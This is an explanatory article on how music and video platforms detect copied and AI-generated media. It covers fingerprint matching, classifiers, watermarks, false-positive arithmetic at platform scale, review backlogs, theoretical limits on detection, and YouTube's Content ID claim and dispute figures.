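# How reliably platforms can detect AI-generated media

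## How platforms recognise copies and synthetic media

Detecting AI-generated media means using software to judge whether a song, voice, image or video came from a generative model, a program that produces such material on request. Music and video platforms have started doing this because anyone can now make and upload synthetic songs in bulk for almost nothing. The platforms already had long experience of finding copies of protected work among users' uploads. YouTube, Google's video platform, built its copy-finding system, Content ID, nearly twenty years ago. Diab (2026), who runs the company's dealings with the recorded-music business, presents Content ID in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* as the inspiration for YouTube's newest measures, including a search for AI imitations of singers' voices.

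The methods for finding copies and recognising synthetic works have little in common, though they look alike from the outside. In both cases, software scans an upload and may flag it, which can cost the uploader money before anyone has listened to the work. The difference between the methods matters most to uploaders whose work the software wrongly flags.

### Matching an upload to a known recording

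Fingerprint matching compares a compact summary of an upload with summaries of known works. For YouTube's Content ID, copyright owners supply reference files of their recordings or videos, and the software checks every new upload against the whole collection. To take part, an owner must hold exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people frequently upload to YouTube, according to the company's *How Content ID works*. Record companies register a sound recording separately from its composition, as YouTube's *Content ID for music partners* explains, so a single song can have several owners.

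YouTube does not describe the matching method in those guides. The classic public account of the technique is Wang's 2003 paper on Shazam, *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*. Wang explained how the phone service identifies a song from a few seconds of sound, and already considered copyright monitoring as a use.

The process starts with a spectrogram, a graph with time on one axis and frequency on the other that shows how much energy the sound has at each point. Shazam's software keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than those around them. A loud note usually remains a peak even when the audio is compressed, recorded on a cheap microphone or mixed with conversation, while quieter detail gets lost. The software then discards the loudness values, leaving a sparse scatter of dots that Wang compares to a star field.

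A single dot is a poor search term because a large music library contains enormous numbers of dots at any given frequency. If the frequency axis has 1,024 steps, a dot carries at most 10 bits of information. The software therefore pairs each dot with several nearby dots and converts each pair into a hash, a short number that works like an index entry. The hash combines the two frequencies with the time between the dots, which gives it about 30 bits and makes it roughly a million times more specific than a single dot.

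If a peak survives noise and compression with probability *p*, a pair survives with a probability of only about *p*², because both peaks have to survive. Pairing each peak with ten others makes up for nearly all of this loss: the chance that the peak and at least one partner survive is *p* × [1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰]. For *p* = 0.5, any given pair survives 25% of the time, but the peak keeps at least one usable pair 49.95% of the time, almost as often as the peak itself survives. Wang estimates that pairing takes about ten times the storage and makes the search about 10,000 times faster.

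To identify an unknown clip, the software computes its hashes in the same way and looks each one up. Every hit yields two times, the position of the hash in the clip and its position in the reference recording. Many hits are accidental, and the difference between their two times varies widely, but hits from a real copy share the same difference. If a clip begins 60 seconds into a song, for example, a hash at second 2 of the clip should turn up at second 62 of the song, and a hash at second 5 should turn up at second 65. The software therefore calculates the difference for every hit and counts how often each value occurs. The count for the most common value is the match's score.

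To decide how high the spike must be to count as a match, Wang's team collected the scores that wrong songs reach by chance, chose an acceptable rate of false matches (0.1% or 0.01%, depending on the use) and set the threshold accordingly, allowing for the size of the library. The team could choose a strict rate because hashes so rarely align by accident. A badly corrupted 15-second sample can be matched even if only 1–2% of its hashes survive. In a trial with 250 excerpts, a library of 10,000 popular tracks and noise recorded in a pub, the system still recognised half of the 15-second excerpts when the noise was about eight times as powerful as the music.

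The method recognises a specific recording rather than a song. It can tell apart two performances by the same artist that a listener could hardly distinguish, and Wang did not expect it to identify concert versions. Later systems replace the hand-picked peaks with neural networks. Google's turns each two-second fragment into a list of 96 numbers, according to *Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Effective Audio Fingerprinting* (2025). The premise is still that a whole track can be identified from a small segment of it (*Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, 2026).

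When Content ID finds a match, it automatically creates a claim, which is the rights holder's assertion that the upload contains its work. The rights holder chooses the consequence in advance. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim can block the video, monetise it by running advertisements, or only track how many people watch. The advertising revenue goes to the rights holder, who sometimes shares it with the uploader. The choice can vary by country, so one video may earn money for a label in one place and be unavailable in another. Music rights holders most often choose to monetise. However, YouTube blocks short vertical videos of one to three minutes for as long as any claim is active, whatever the rights holder chose.

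### Scoring an upload with a classifier

A new synthetic song has no original to match, so platforms use a classifier, a model trained to score how likely an upload is to be AI-generated. Developers train it on many examples labelled as human-made or synthetic, adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups.

A detector trained on poorly chosen examples may learn to separate human from synthetic music by the wrong features. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), from the French music service Deezer, describes this problem in unusual detail. If the human examples were mostly classical and the synthetic ones mostly rap and pop, the model might only learn to recognise classical music. File formats can cause the same problem. Every song from Riffusion, one of the generators the paper discusses, was an MP3 at the same bitrate, so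 a model could score well by recognising the bitrate.

Music generators typically contain one component that compresses sound into a compact code and another that rebuilds sound from the code. The Deezer researchers passed 25,000 human-made tracks from an open archive through nine versions of this process, which gave them 250,000 tracks including the originals. Each original and its nine copies had the same tune, performance and bitrate, so the only systematic difference was the faint traces that rebuilding leaves in the spectrum. The researchers trained the model on 0.8-second snippets, drawing real and rebuilt music equally often, and held back a fifth of the songs for testing.

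A trained classifier gives each upload a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by its operator. The platform then decides what action to take on flagged uploads. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of music detectors, applied a threshold of 0.5 to the commercial detector Ircam Amplify. Another commercial product in the comparison, Resemble AI, returned only "Real" or "Fake", with no score.

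Afchar and colleagues warn against reading a detector's score of 0.7 as meaning that 70% of a song is synthetic, and their experiments support the warning. When they altered synthetic tracks or used tracks from generators whose output was not in the training data, their detector's accuracy often fell close to zero. Guessing would have got about half of the tracks right, so the detector was labelling almost all of them as human. They infer that it detects the traces of particular generators and returns "real" by default when it finds none. A low score can therefore come from either a human musician or an unseen generator, and the score alone cannot show which.

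### What an accused uploader can check

An uploader who receives a Content ID claim can open a page that names the claimant and identifies the claimed content. Both sides can listen to the upload and the original, and an outsider could check the same evidence. Disputed matches in Shazam's early days could also be settled by comparing the two recordings. Users occasionally reported false matches, but Wang writes that the software had often been right, because one track had sampled or plagiarised the other.

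Being able to inspect the evidence for a match is an advantage, but it does not guarantee a fair result. A correct match shows only that two stretches of sound or video are the same, not whether the claimant owns the work or whether the uploader had permission or a legal exception. An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can file a dispute, the first formal objection, but YouTube states that it does not mediate copyright disputes. It also warns that a dispute without a valid reason may lead the owner to request removal of the video, which is riskier for the uploader than the original claim.

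When a classifier flags a song, the uploader has no second recording to compare it with. A score of 0.93 reflects a statistical pattern that the model learned from thousands of other files, so the uploader cannot contest it by disputing who owns the material or producing a licence. Drafts, session files and bandmates' statements may help show how the song was made, but they do not explain the score, and somebody at the platform has to decide whether they outweigh it. Afchar and colleagues point to students who had great trouble proving their good faith after an AI-text checker wrongly flagged their work. They note that commercial music detectors, like those checkers, have closed code and no published research behind them.

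Better tools could narrow the gap. The same researchers call for interpretable detectors, so that people can examine why a detector made a prediction and deal with false positives. If a detector displayed the suspicious traces, the uploader would have something to contest. Doing so would still take an expert, whereas almost anyone can hear whether two recordings are the same.

Content ID claims and AI flags also differ in who is responsible for them. A Content ID claim belongs to a named owner, who can release it. An AI flag comes from the platform itself, which also rules on any objection it agrees to hear. YouTube announced on 4 December 2026 that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, observes that the company had not explained how anyone could contest such a classification.

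### Likeness detection, watermarks and provenance records

Three other techniques fall between matching and classifying. One of them, likeness detection, searches uploads for simulations of an enrolled person's face or voice. To enrol a face at YouTube, a creator provides a government ID and a short selfie video, which serves as a reference much as a label's recording does in Content ID. The software scans each new upload once and lists possible matches. YouTube's help page warns that these may include genuine footage, such as clips of the creator's own videos on other channels. The software only matches faces to the reference, so the creator has to check whether a matched face is synthetic before deciding whether to request removal. YouTube considers parody and satire when it rules on a request. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* describes a pilot group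 that later gained access to the tool, and in December 2026 the company began to offer a version for singing voices.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. The detector looks for a known signal, so a clear hit is more specific evidence than a classifier's score. Watermarking works only if the generator's maker adds the signal and it survives later editing, so a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a file is not AI-generated. Afchar and colleagues suggest that watermarking by AI companies could stop most casual users from spreading unlicensed synthetic music, though they regard the technique as seriously flawed.

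A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states how somebody made and edited the work. The signature lets a recipient confirm who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. Of all the techniques, this one comes closest to giving honest musicians evidence of how they made their work, because a record can document human work as well as machine work. But a file can lose its attached data when software converts or re-saves it, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is accurate.

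### Counting the errors

A platform can flag real media as AI-generated or miss media that is AI-generated, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. As an invented example, suppose that a service receives 1,000 uploads, of which 100 are AI-generated, and its classifier sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
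| Human-made | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all uploads that are AI-generated, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of AI-generated items that the classifier fails to flag, 10 in 100, or 10%. Researchers often instead report the share it does flag, called the detection rate or "recall", which is 90% here. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the classifier wrongly flags, 18 in 900, or 2%.

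Precision is the share of flagged items that really are AI-generated, which is what an accused musician would want to know. In the example, it is 90 out of 108, or about 83%. The other 18 flagged tracks are human-made. They make up only 2% of all human-made tracks but about 17% of flagged tracks, so a company can truthfully advertise a 2% error rate even though about one in six of its accusations is false.

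Plain accuracy is less informative than either. The classifier in the table sorts 972 of the 1,000 uploads correctly, or 97.2%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%. Liu and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of human-made tracks correctly left unflagged. On this measure, the classifier scores 94% and the program that flags nothing scores 50%.

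A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI-generated uploads. For example, the same classifier might flag 70 of the AI-generated uploads and only 3 of the human-made ones. The false positive rate would fall to 0.3% and precision would rise to 96%, but the miss rate would triple to 30%. The right threshold depends on what the platform does with flagged songs. A platform that only labels them can tolerate more false positives than one that deletes them.

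### What counts as AI-generated

The table has rows for AI-generated and human-made work, but many songs fit neither. These are hybrid works, which people made partly with generative AI. Automated steps such as pitch correction, time-stretching and vocal isolation already pervade music production, according to the law firm CMS. Boles cites a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists used AI somewhere in their process.

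Songs that are only partly AI-generated are awkward to classify. An Australian producer recently made a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums, and it reached number two on the chart of Australian singles. AP's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* describes a new rule that bars tracks "wholly generated" by AI. As worded, the rule does not seem to cover a record with a human-written song and a human producer, even if the vocals are synthetic throughout.

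Platforms set different thresholds for what counts as AI-generated music. Bandcamp, an online music shop, prohibits music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). In June 2026 the streaming service Tidal adopted a similar definition, "wholly or substantially generated", quoted in TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music*. Tidal began by labelling only wholly synthetic tracks. The music distributor RouteNote reported that Tidal planned to extend the label to substantially synthetic tracks as its detection technology improved.

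YouTube withholds subscription money only from fully AI-generated tracks, but it also labels songs in which AI played a significant role. Spotify says its "AI Persona" badge describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, according to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). A human singer could therefore use a great deal of AI and not carry the badge.

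These definitions change the error figures even when the software stays the same. Suppose that 12 of the 18 human-made tracks flagged by the example classifier are human compositions with AI-generated vocals, and that the batch contains no other hybrids. All 18 flags are mistakes under a rule against wholly synthetic music, but if the rule also covers substantial AI use, those 12 are correct and precision rises from 83% to 94%. An accuracy claim therefore means little until its author specifies how the test treated hybrids. Liu and colleagues include a separate category for hybrids, but define it narrowly as human compositions that an AI model later remixed, which excludes songs with a machine-written melody and a human singer. Afchar and colleagues consider it an open question how a detector should score a mixture of real and synthetic parts.

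### What follows a flag

A flag's effect depends on the platform's rules, so the same mistaken flag can be a nuisance on one service and end a release on another. Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, compares the rules at four services and finds that they differ widely.

The mildest consequence is a label. YouTube Music, Tidal and Deezer all label AI-generated tracks, though by different criteria. A labelled song stays available, but the musician can still lose listeners, since Deezer lets users hide songs it has marked as AI.

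Excluding a song from recommendations goes further, because the service keeps the song but doesn't suggest it to new listeners. Deezer does this to fully AI-generated music. Spotify excludes music from profiles with the AI Persona badge from both staff-curated and algorithmic recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). Uploaders may find this penalty hard to notice, since low listening figures have many possible causes.

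On YouTube, a fully AI-generated track loses its share of subscription income but can still earn advertising revenue. Tidal announced in June that it would pay no royalties on such tracks from 15 July, according to Mixdown's *Tidal will stop paying royalties on 100% AI-generated music from July 15* (2026).

Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, reports that from 9 December Tidal will reject new tracks generated entirely by AI and remove existing ones, but still allow AI-assisted music. In less than five months, the penalty for a track wrongly judged to be wholly AI-generated will have risen from a label and lost royalties to removal.

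Closing an account is the heaviest penalty because it also affects work that the software never flagged. YouTube deliberately separates automated copyright matches from this penalty. A Content ID claim normally affects only the video, while a strike against the account follows a valid removal request, a separate legal step by the copyright owner. Flynn's comparison of AI rules includes a ban on tracks but no case of a service closing an account because of an AI flag alone.

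## Calculating errors at the scale of a platform

The proportion of a detector's flags that are false depends on both its error rates and the prevalence of AI-generated music. When a service receives little AI-generated music, its detector has few chances to flag a track correctly and many chances to flag one wrongly.

### Precision depends on prevalence

Let *p* stand for prevalence, *T* for the detection rate and *F* for the false positive rate. Correct flags make up a share *pT* of all uploads, and false flags make up a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives precision:

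precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

A detector that catches 90% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones would produce the following flags for every 100,000 uploads.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

The detector is the same in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that a track is AI-generated by *T*/*F*, which is 90 here. When half of all uploads are AI-generated, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a flag raises them to 90 to 1. When one upload in a thousand is AI-generated, the odds start at 1 to 999 and a flag raises them only to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

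In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) apply the same rates to a hypothetical system that screens calls and messages for impostors. If 0.1% of 100,000 interactions are attacks, the system stops 90 of the 100 attacks and interrupts 999 legitimate interactions. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. Since people rarely know the true prevalence, they recommend calculating precision for a range of plausible values.

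Prevalence can vary just as widely within one music service. New tracks from unknown accounts may be mostly synthetic, while an archive of recordings made before music generators existed contains no synthetic music, so every flag there is a false positive.

The formula also gives the false positive rate that a platform needs. Suppose a platform wants 99% of its flags to be correct and its detector catches 90% of synthetic tracks. *F* can be as high as 0.9% at 50% prevalence, but only about 0.009%, or one human-made track in 11,000, at 1% prevalence.

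Some uses of a flag require less than 99% precision. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector's score may be good enough to decide which files to examine first but far too weak to support a public accusation. By that reasoning, 48% precision would be reasonable for selecting tracks for human review but far too low for removing them automatically.

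### False flags per day and per artist

Now assume a music service receives 180,000 tracks a day, half of them human-made. An even split is realistic. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026), a paper on detecting music from new generators, cites Deezer's report that fully AI-generated tracks exceeded half of its submissions on some days in June 2026.

With the same detector, the service correctly flags 81,000 tracks a day, misses 9,000 and wrongly flags 900. Nearly 99% of its flags are correct, but it still wrongly flags about 330,000 tracks a year. A false positive rate of 0.01% would reduce the number of wrongly flagged tracks from 900 to 9 a day.

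Precision can also improve without any benefit to musicians. If AI-generated uploads doubled while human uploads stayed the same, precision would rise from 98.9% to 99.4%, but the service would still wrongly flag 900 tracks a day. The number of false flags depends only on the number of human uploads and on *F*.

An artist's risk of a false flag grows with each release. If *F* is 1% and errors are independent, an artist with 20 tracks has an 18% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). If *F* is 0.01%, the chance is 0.2%.

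However, errors are unlikely to be independent. An artist's tracks often share instruments, software, a recording space and an export format. If one of these produces a pattern that resembles a generator's traces, the detector is likely to flag several of the artist's tracks.

If 10,000 artists each have 20 human-made tracks and *F* is 1%, the detector produces about 2,000 false flags, however they are distributed among the artists. If errors are independent, roughly 1,800 artists receive at least one flag, and most of them receive only one. If errors depend entirely on the artist, only 100 artists are affected, but the detector flags every track they have released. Real catalogues probably fall between these extremes. A reviewer who sees all 20 of an artist's tracks flagged may treat this as overwhelming evidence, even when all the flags stem from one mistake.

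Error rates also differ between collections. Du and colleagues set their detector to a 5% false positive rate, then tested it on human music from two unfamiliar sources. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of tracks from one and 6.6% from the other. Jia and colleagues recommend judging a detector by its performance in the worst conditions it is likely to be used in, as well as by its average performance. For a music service, that would mean testing it separately on different genres, production methods and file formats.

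### How hard it is to prove a low error rate

A false positive rate of 0.01% is difficult to verify because errors are rare. If the true rate is *F*, the probability that a detector makes no errors on *n* independent human-made tracks is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*F*. A test with no false positives in *n* human-made tracks therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

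A perfect result on 1,000 tracks is thus compatible with a false-flag rate of 0.3%, which would mean 270 false flags a day at the imagined service. To support a claim of 0.01%, a company needs to test about 30,000 human tracks without a false flag. If the test produces one false flag, the company needs about 47,000 tracks.

Research datasets are often smaller than that. For one test of false positives, Liu and colleagues assembled 8,672 human-made tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. Even if a detector flagged none of these tracks, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.035%, or 31 false flags a day.

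Even a detector with high overall accuracy can also produce many false flags at this scale. Afchar and colleagues distinguished human recordings from artificially rebuilt ones with 99.8% accuracy. If the error rate were 0.2% for both kinds of track, the service would wrongly flag 180 human-made tracks a day.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the test tracks are independent and resemble the music the platform receives. Suppose a company tests 30,000 tracks, 20 from each of 1,500 artists. If errors depend entirely on the artist, the test contains only 1,500 independent observations, and a perfect result would rule out only error rates above 0.2%.

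Test tracks from before 2010 are almost certainly human-made, but they were made without today's production software, so a detector's low error rate on them may not hold for new releases. Recent tracks are more representative, but some of those labelled as human-made may be AI-generated.

Even a few mislabelled tracks can distort a strict threshold. Developers typically set the threshold so that only the permitted share of music labelled as human scores above it. For a false positive rate of 0.01%, the three or so highest scores in 30,000 tracks determine the threshold. If those tracks are actually AI-generated, the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss similar AI-generated music.

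Du and colleagues examined suspicious accounts on Jamendo, one of their sources of human music, and found 32 tracks that were probably AI-generated. After they removed these tracks, the detection rate for the commercial generator Suno rose from 47.3% to 84.9% at the same 5% false positive target.

### Adding a test for each new generator

Detectors perform poorly on unseen generators, so a platform can add a separate test for each new generator and flag a track if any test is positive. The existing tests can stay as they are, but each new test adds another chance of wrongly flagging a human musician's work.

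If each of *k* tests has a false positive rate of *a* and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly flags a human track is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ. Twelve tests would wrongly flag 46% of human tracks at a rate of 5% each, and 11% at a rate of 1% each.

The Šidák correction, which the statistician Zbyněk Šidák published in 1967, reverses the calculation. To keep the overall rate at *A*, each of *k* tests can have a rate of at most 1 − (1 − *A*)^(1/*k*). For 12 tests and an overall rate of 5%, that is about 0.43% each.

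| Number of tests | Overall rate if each test has a rate of 5% | Rate per test for an overall rate of 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.27% |
| 12 | 46.0% | 0.43% |
| 24 | 70.8% | 0.21% |

Tests that examine the same features of a track tend to make the same mistakes, so actual rates grow more slowly than the table suggests. Without the correction, the false positive rate in Du and colleagues' experiment rose from 3.8% with one test to 33.6% with twelve, and to 41.0% on music from unfamiliar sources. With the correction, it stayed below 5% on familiar sources but reached as much as 7.9% on unfamiliar ones.

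An overall false positive rate of 5% is far too high for the imagined service because it would mean 4,500 false flags a day. For 12 tests to reach 0.01% overall, each would need a rate of about one in 120,000. Estimating the threshold for that rate directly would take well over 120,000 human-made tracks. The correction also makes every test stricter, so the detector misses more synthetic music, particularly from generators that were already hard to recognise.

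Combining detectors does not guarantee better results. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, a combination of detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one detector alone. At 1% prevalence, the single detector's precision was 57%, and the combination's was 13%.

### When appeals exceed review capacity

Human review can correct false flags, but only if reviewers can keep up. With 900 false flags and 81,000 correct ones a day, the music service would receive 2,070 appeals a day if half of the wrongly flagged uploaders and 2% of the correctly flagged ones appealed. Of these appeals, 450 would be justified and 1,620 would not. Fifty reviewers who each decide 40 cases a day can handle only 2,000, so the backlog would grow by 70 cases a day.

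The daily excess is only 70 cases, but it accumulates. After *d* days, the backlog is *d* times that excess, and reviewers must clear it before they reach a new appeal. The next table changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Appeals a day | Backlog after 30 days | Backlog after a year | Wait after a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 1,845 | none | none | under a day |
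| 1% | 2,070 | 2,100 | 25,550 | 13 days |
| 2% | 2,520 | 15,600 | 189,800 | 95 days |

Doubling the false positive rate from 1% to 2% increases appeals by only 22% but multiplies the backlog by more than seven. At a 1% false positive rate, only 22% of appeals are justified, so a wrongly accused musician waits behind many uploaders whose work was correctly flagged.

Delays can grow sharply even before appeals exceed capacity, because cases arrive in bursts and reviewers cannot save idle time for the next burst. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its content moderation. In one example, moving a queue to a different review centre increased that centre's workload by 3%, from 96.4% to 99.6% of its available hours. The average time to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,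 this time is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of capacity in use, so the same change would increase it ninefold.

Platforms can also have people review uncertain cases before acting on them. They commonly remove posts that score above one threshold, keep those that score below a lower one and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that fixed thresholds don't account for how busy the reviewers are. A surge of borderline posts overwhelms them, while in a quiet period they have time to catch errors in posts they aren't sent. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review only when the expected harm of an automated mistake outweighs the delay that adding the post would cause.

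Their model assumes that reviewers reach the right answer on every post they examine. This is doubtful for music. In a Deezer listening test that Du and colleagues cite, 97% of 9,000 participants could not distinguish fully AI-generated songs from human ones. Reviewers would have to examine session files or other evidence of how a musician made the track, so they may not get through 40 cases a day.

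### A theoretical ceiling on detection

Even the assumed detection rate of 90% may become unattainable as synthetic music grows more like human music. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on the performance of even the best possible detector, which depends on how much human and machine output differ.

The AUROC measures a detector's performance as the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Prevalence does not affect the AUROC, so a detector's precision can collapse while its AUROC stays the same, as Ho and colleagues point out.

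Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the human and machine sources differ. It is the largest difference, for any set of possible outputs, between the probability that a human work falls in the set and the probability that a machine's work does. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every output equally often and 1 if their outputs never overlap.

Suppose all music were either fast or slow, and 60% of human tracks but only 50% of AI-generated tracks were fast. TV would be 0.1. The best rule would flag slow tracks, which would catch 50% of the AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag 40% of the human ones. The gap between these rates is also 0.1.

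The same limit applies to real detectors. At any threshold, a detector picks out some set of outputs, so *T* − *F* cannot exceed TV. The curve can therefore never rise above *T* = *F* + TV, and *T* cannot exceed 1. The area under these two limits gives Sadasivan and colleagues' result:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A total variation distance (TV) of 0.5 between human and machine output limits a detector's AUROC to 0.875, and a TV of 0.2 limits it to 0.68. To catch 90% of synthetic items with a false positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to support accusations only if human and machine output remain very different.

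The formula is a proven theorem, but it does not show that TV will shrink. Sadasivan and colleagues find it plausible that better models will imitate human writing more closely, though they acknowledge that TV is extremely hard to measure for real text. Two of their experiments support the premise, but in heavily simplified settings. The first used an artificial language simple enough for an exact calculation, and larger models came closer to the original. The second compared human web pages with text from four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, after reducing the vocabulary to five categories. The estimated distance again fell as the models grew.

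### More samples can restore detectability

A detector's maximum accuracy depends on how much material it analyzes. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that even a small difference between human and AI text becomes detectable with enough samples from the same source. For instance, it is easier to judge whether a bot runs a social media account from hundreds of posts than from one.

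In the example of fast and slow music, a single track is weak evidence of whether its source is human or synthetic. But a human catalogue of 100 independent tracks would contain about 60 fast ones, and a synthetic catalogue of the same size about 50. The TV between the catalogues would be about 0.69, up from 0.1 for single tracks. With 400 tracks, it would be about 0.96.

In general, if the sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially as independent samples accumulate. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If generators halve that distance, a detector needs about four times as many samples, and more still if the samples depend on one another, as sentences on the same topic do.

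In tests on news articles, Wikipedia passages and machine-written counterparts, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source together. Ready-made detectors improved from around 50% to 90% as passages grew longer. Automated paraphrasing reduced performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

The reply is compatible with the ceiling because the original formula still holds when TV refers to the whole collection of samples. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, calls the original conclusion too pessimistic because it ignores the length and number of available texts. But someone who has to judge a single short text cannot simply collect more text.

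### What carries over from text to audio

Both results hold for any two sources, so they apply to songs and voices as well as text. For audio, TV measures all differences between files, including inaudible ones. A generator could therefore fool every listener and still leave traces that make its output easy to detect.

Afchar and colleagues' detector was 99.8% accurate at telling human tracks from rebuilt ones. If the test had equal numbers of each, *T* − *F* was 0.996, so TV would have to be at least that high for those recordings. The ceiling therefore did not limit their detector. It failed on unseen generators because it had not learned their traces, not because the traces didn't exist.

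Those traces may disappear as developers improve sound quality, and ordinary processing can weaken them. Converting all uploads to the same compressed format cannot increase TV and may reduce it. Watermarks have the opposite effect because they are designed to make a generator's output differ from human work.

A song's length helps detection less than the number of snippets would suggest. A three-minute song contains 225 snippets of the 0.8-second length that Afchar and colleagues used for training, but these share a voice, a mix and a file format, so they provide far fewer than 225 independent pieces of evidence. A hybrid work complicates the calculation further because its snippets may come from both human and synthetic sources.

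A platform could also pool detection results across an account's tracks. This would work best for accounts that upload synthetic songs in bulk, because they provide many samples. It would be riskier for a musician whose production style repeatedly triggers false flags, because the repeated errors would look like stronger evidence that the music is synthetic. Pooling would not help with a newcomer who has uploaded only one song.

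## What platforms' own enforcement figures show

YouTube operates on a much larger scale than even a music service with 180,000 uploads a day. Rights holders made 2.5 billion claims through its Content ID system in 2025. Uploaders disputed about one claim in 195, and two thirds of those disputes ended in their favour. These figures reflect how uploaders and rights holders behaved, and a neutral judge reviewed hardly any of the claims, so they don't give a reliable error rate.

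### Ten years of claims and disputes

Google (2016) reported in *How Google Fights Piracy* that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims and that copyright owners "affirmatively agree" with 25% of the disputes. Google (2018) again put disputes below 1% but reported that more than 60% of them ended in the uploader's favour. The later figure seems to include claims that lapsed because the owner never replied, as YouTube's figures do today. That probably explains the increase better than copyright owners agreeing with far more disputes.

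YouTube began publishing totals for copyright claims in December 2021. Content ID accounted for over 99% of all copyright actions on the site, according to YouTube's announcement, *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. YouTube's first report counted 722,649,569 claims in the first half of 2021. The full-year total was nearly 1.5 billion, according to *YouTube Processed Nearly 1.5 Billion Content ID Claims in 2021* (2022), an article on TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright and piracy.

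YouTube's count of Content ID copyright claims dipped very slightly in early 2022 and then climbed. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* for the second half of that year lists 826 million claims. The count was close to a billion in the first half of 2023 (TorrentFreak's *YouTube Content ID Copyright Claims Increased 25% in a Year*) and more than a billion in the second half, according to YouTube. The annual total reached 2.2 billion in 2024 (TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*) and 2,502,941,368 in 2025 (TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*).

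| Period | Claims | Disputes | Share disputed | Disputes ending for the uploader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jan–Jun 2021 | 722.6 million | 3.7 million | 0.51% | over 60% |
| Jul–Dec 2021 | 759.5 million | 3.8 million | 0.5% | 62% |
| Jan–Jun 2022 | 758.0 million | 3.7 million | 0.49% | over 55% |
| Jul–Dec 2022 | 826.2 million | about 4.2 million at most | about 0.5% at most | over 60% |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 1,016.1 million | 4.2 million | 0.41% | 66.4% |
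| 2024 | 2.2 billion | about 12 million | about 0.54% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2,502.9 million | 12.8 million | 0.51% | 67.4% |

The 2024 count of disputes is an estimate based on the published dispute rates. TorrentFreak mentions 22 million for that year, but that is 1% of 2.2 billion, and YouTube said only that the share was below 1%.

Between 2021 and 2025, claims grew by 69% and disputes by about 71%, so the share of claims that uploaders disputed hardly changed. Small differences between the rows mean little because YouTube counted the first period's disputes in July 2021, almost as soon as the period ended, but waited about three months for later periods and so included more late disputes. Also, since September 2022, some uploaders whose videos are blocked have been able to appeal without filing a dispute first, so their objections don't appear in the dispute column.

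### Following a billion claims to their end

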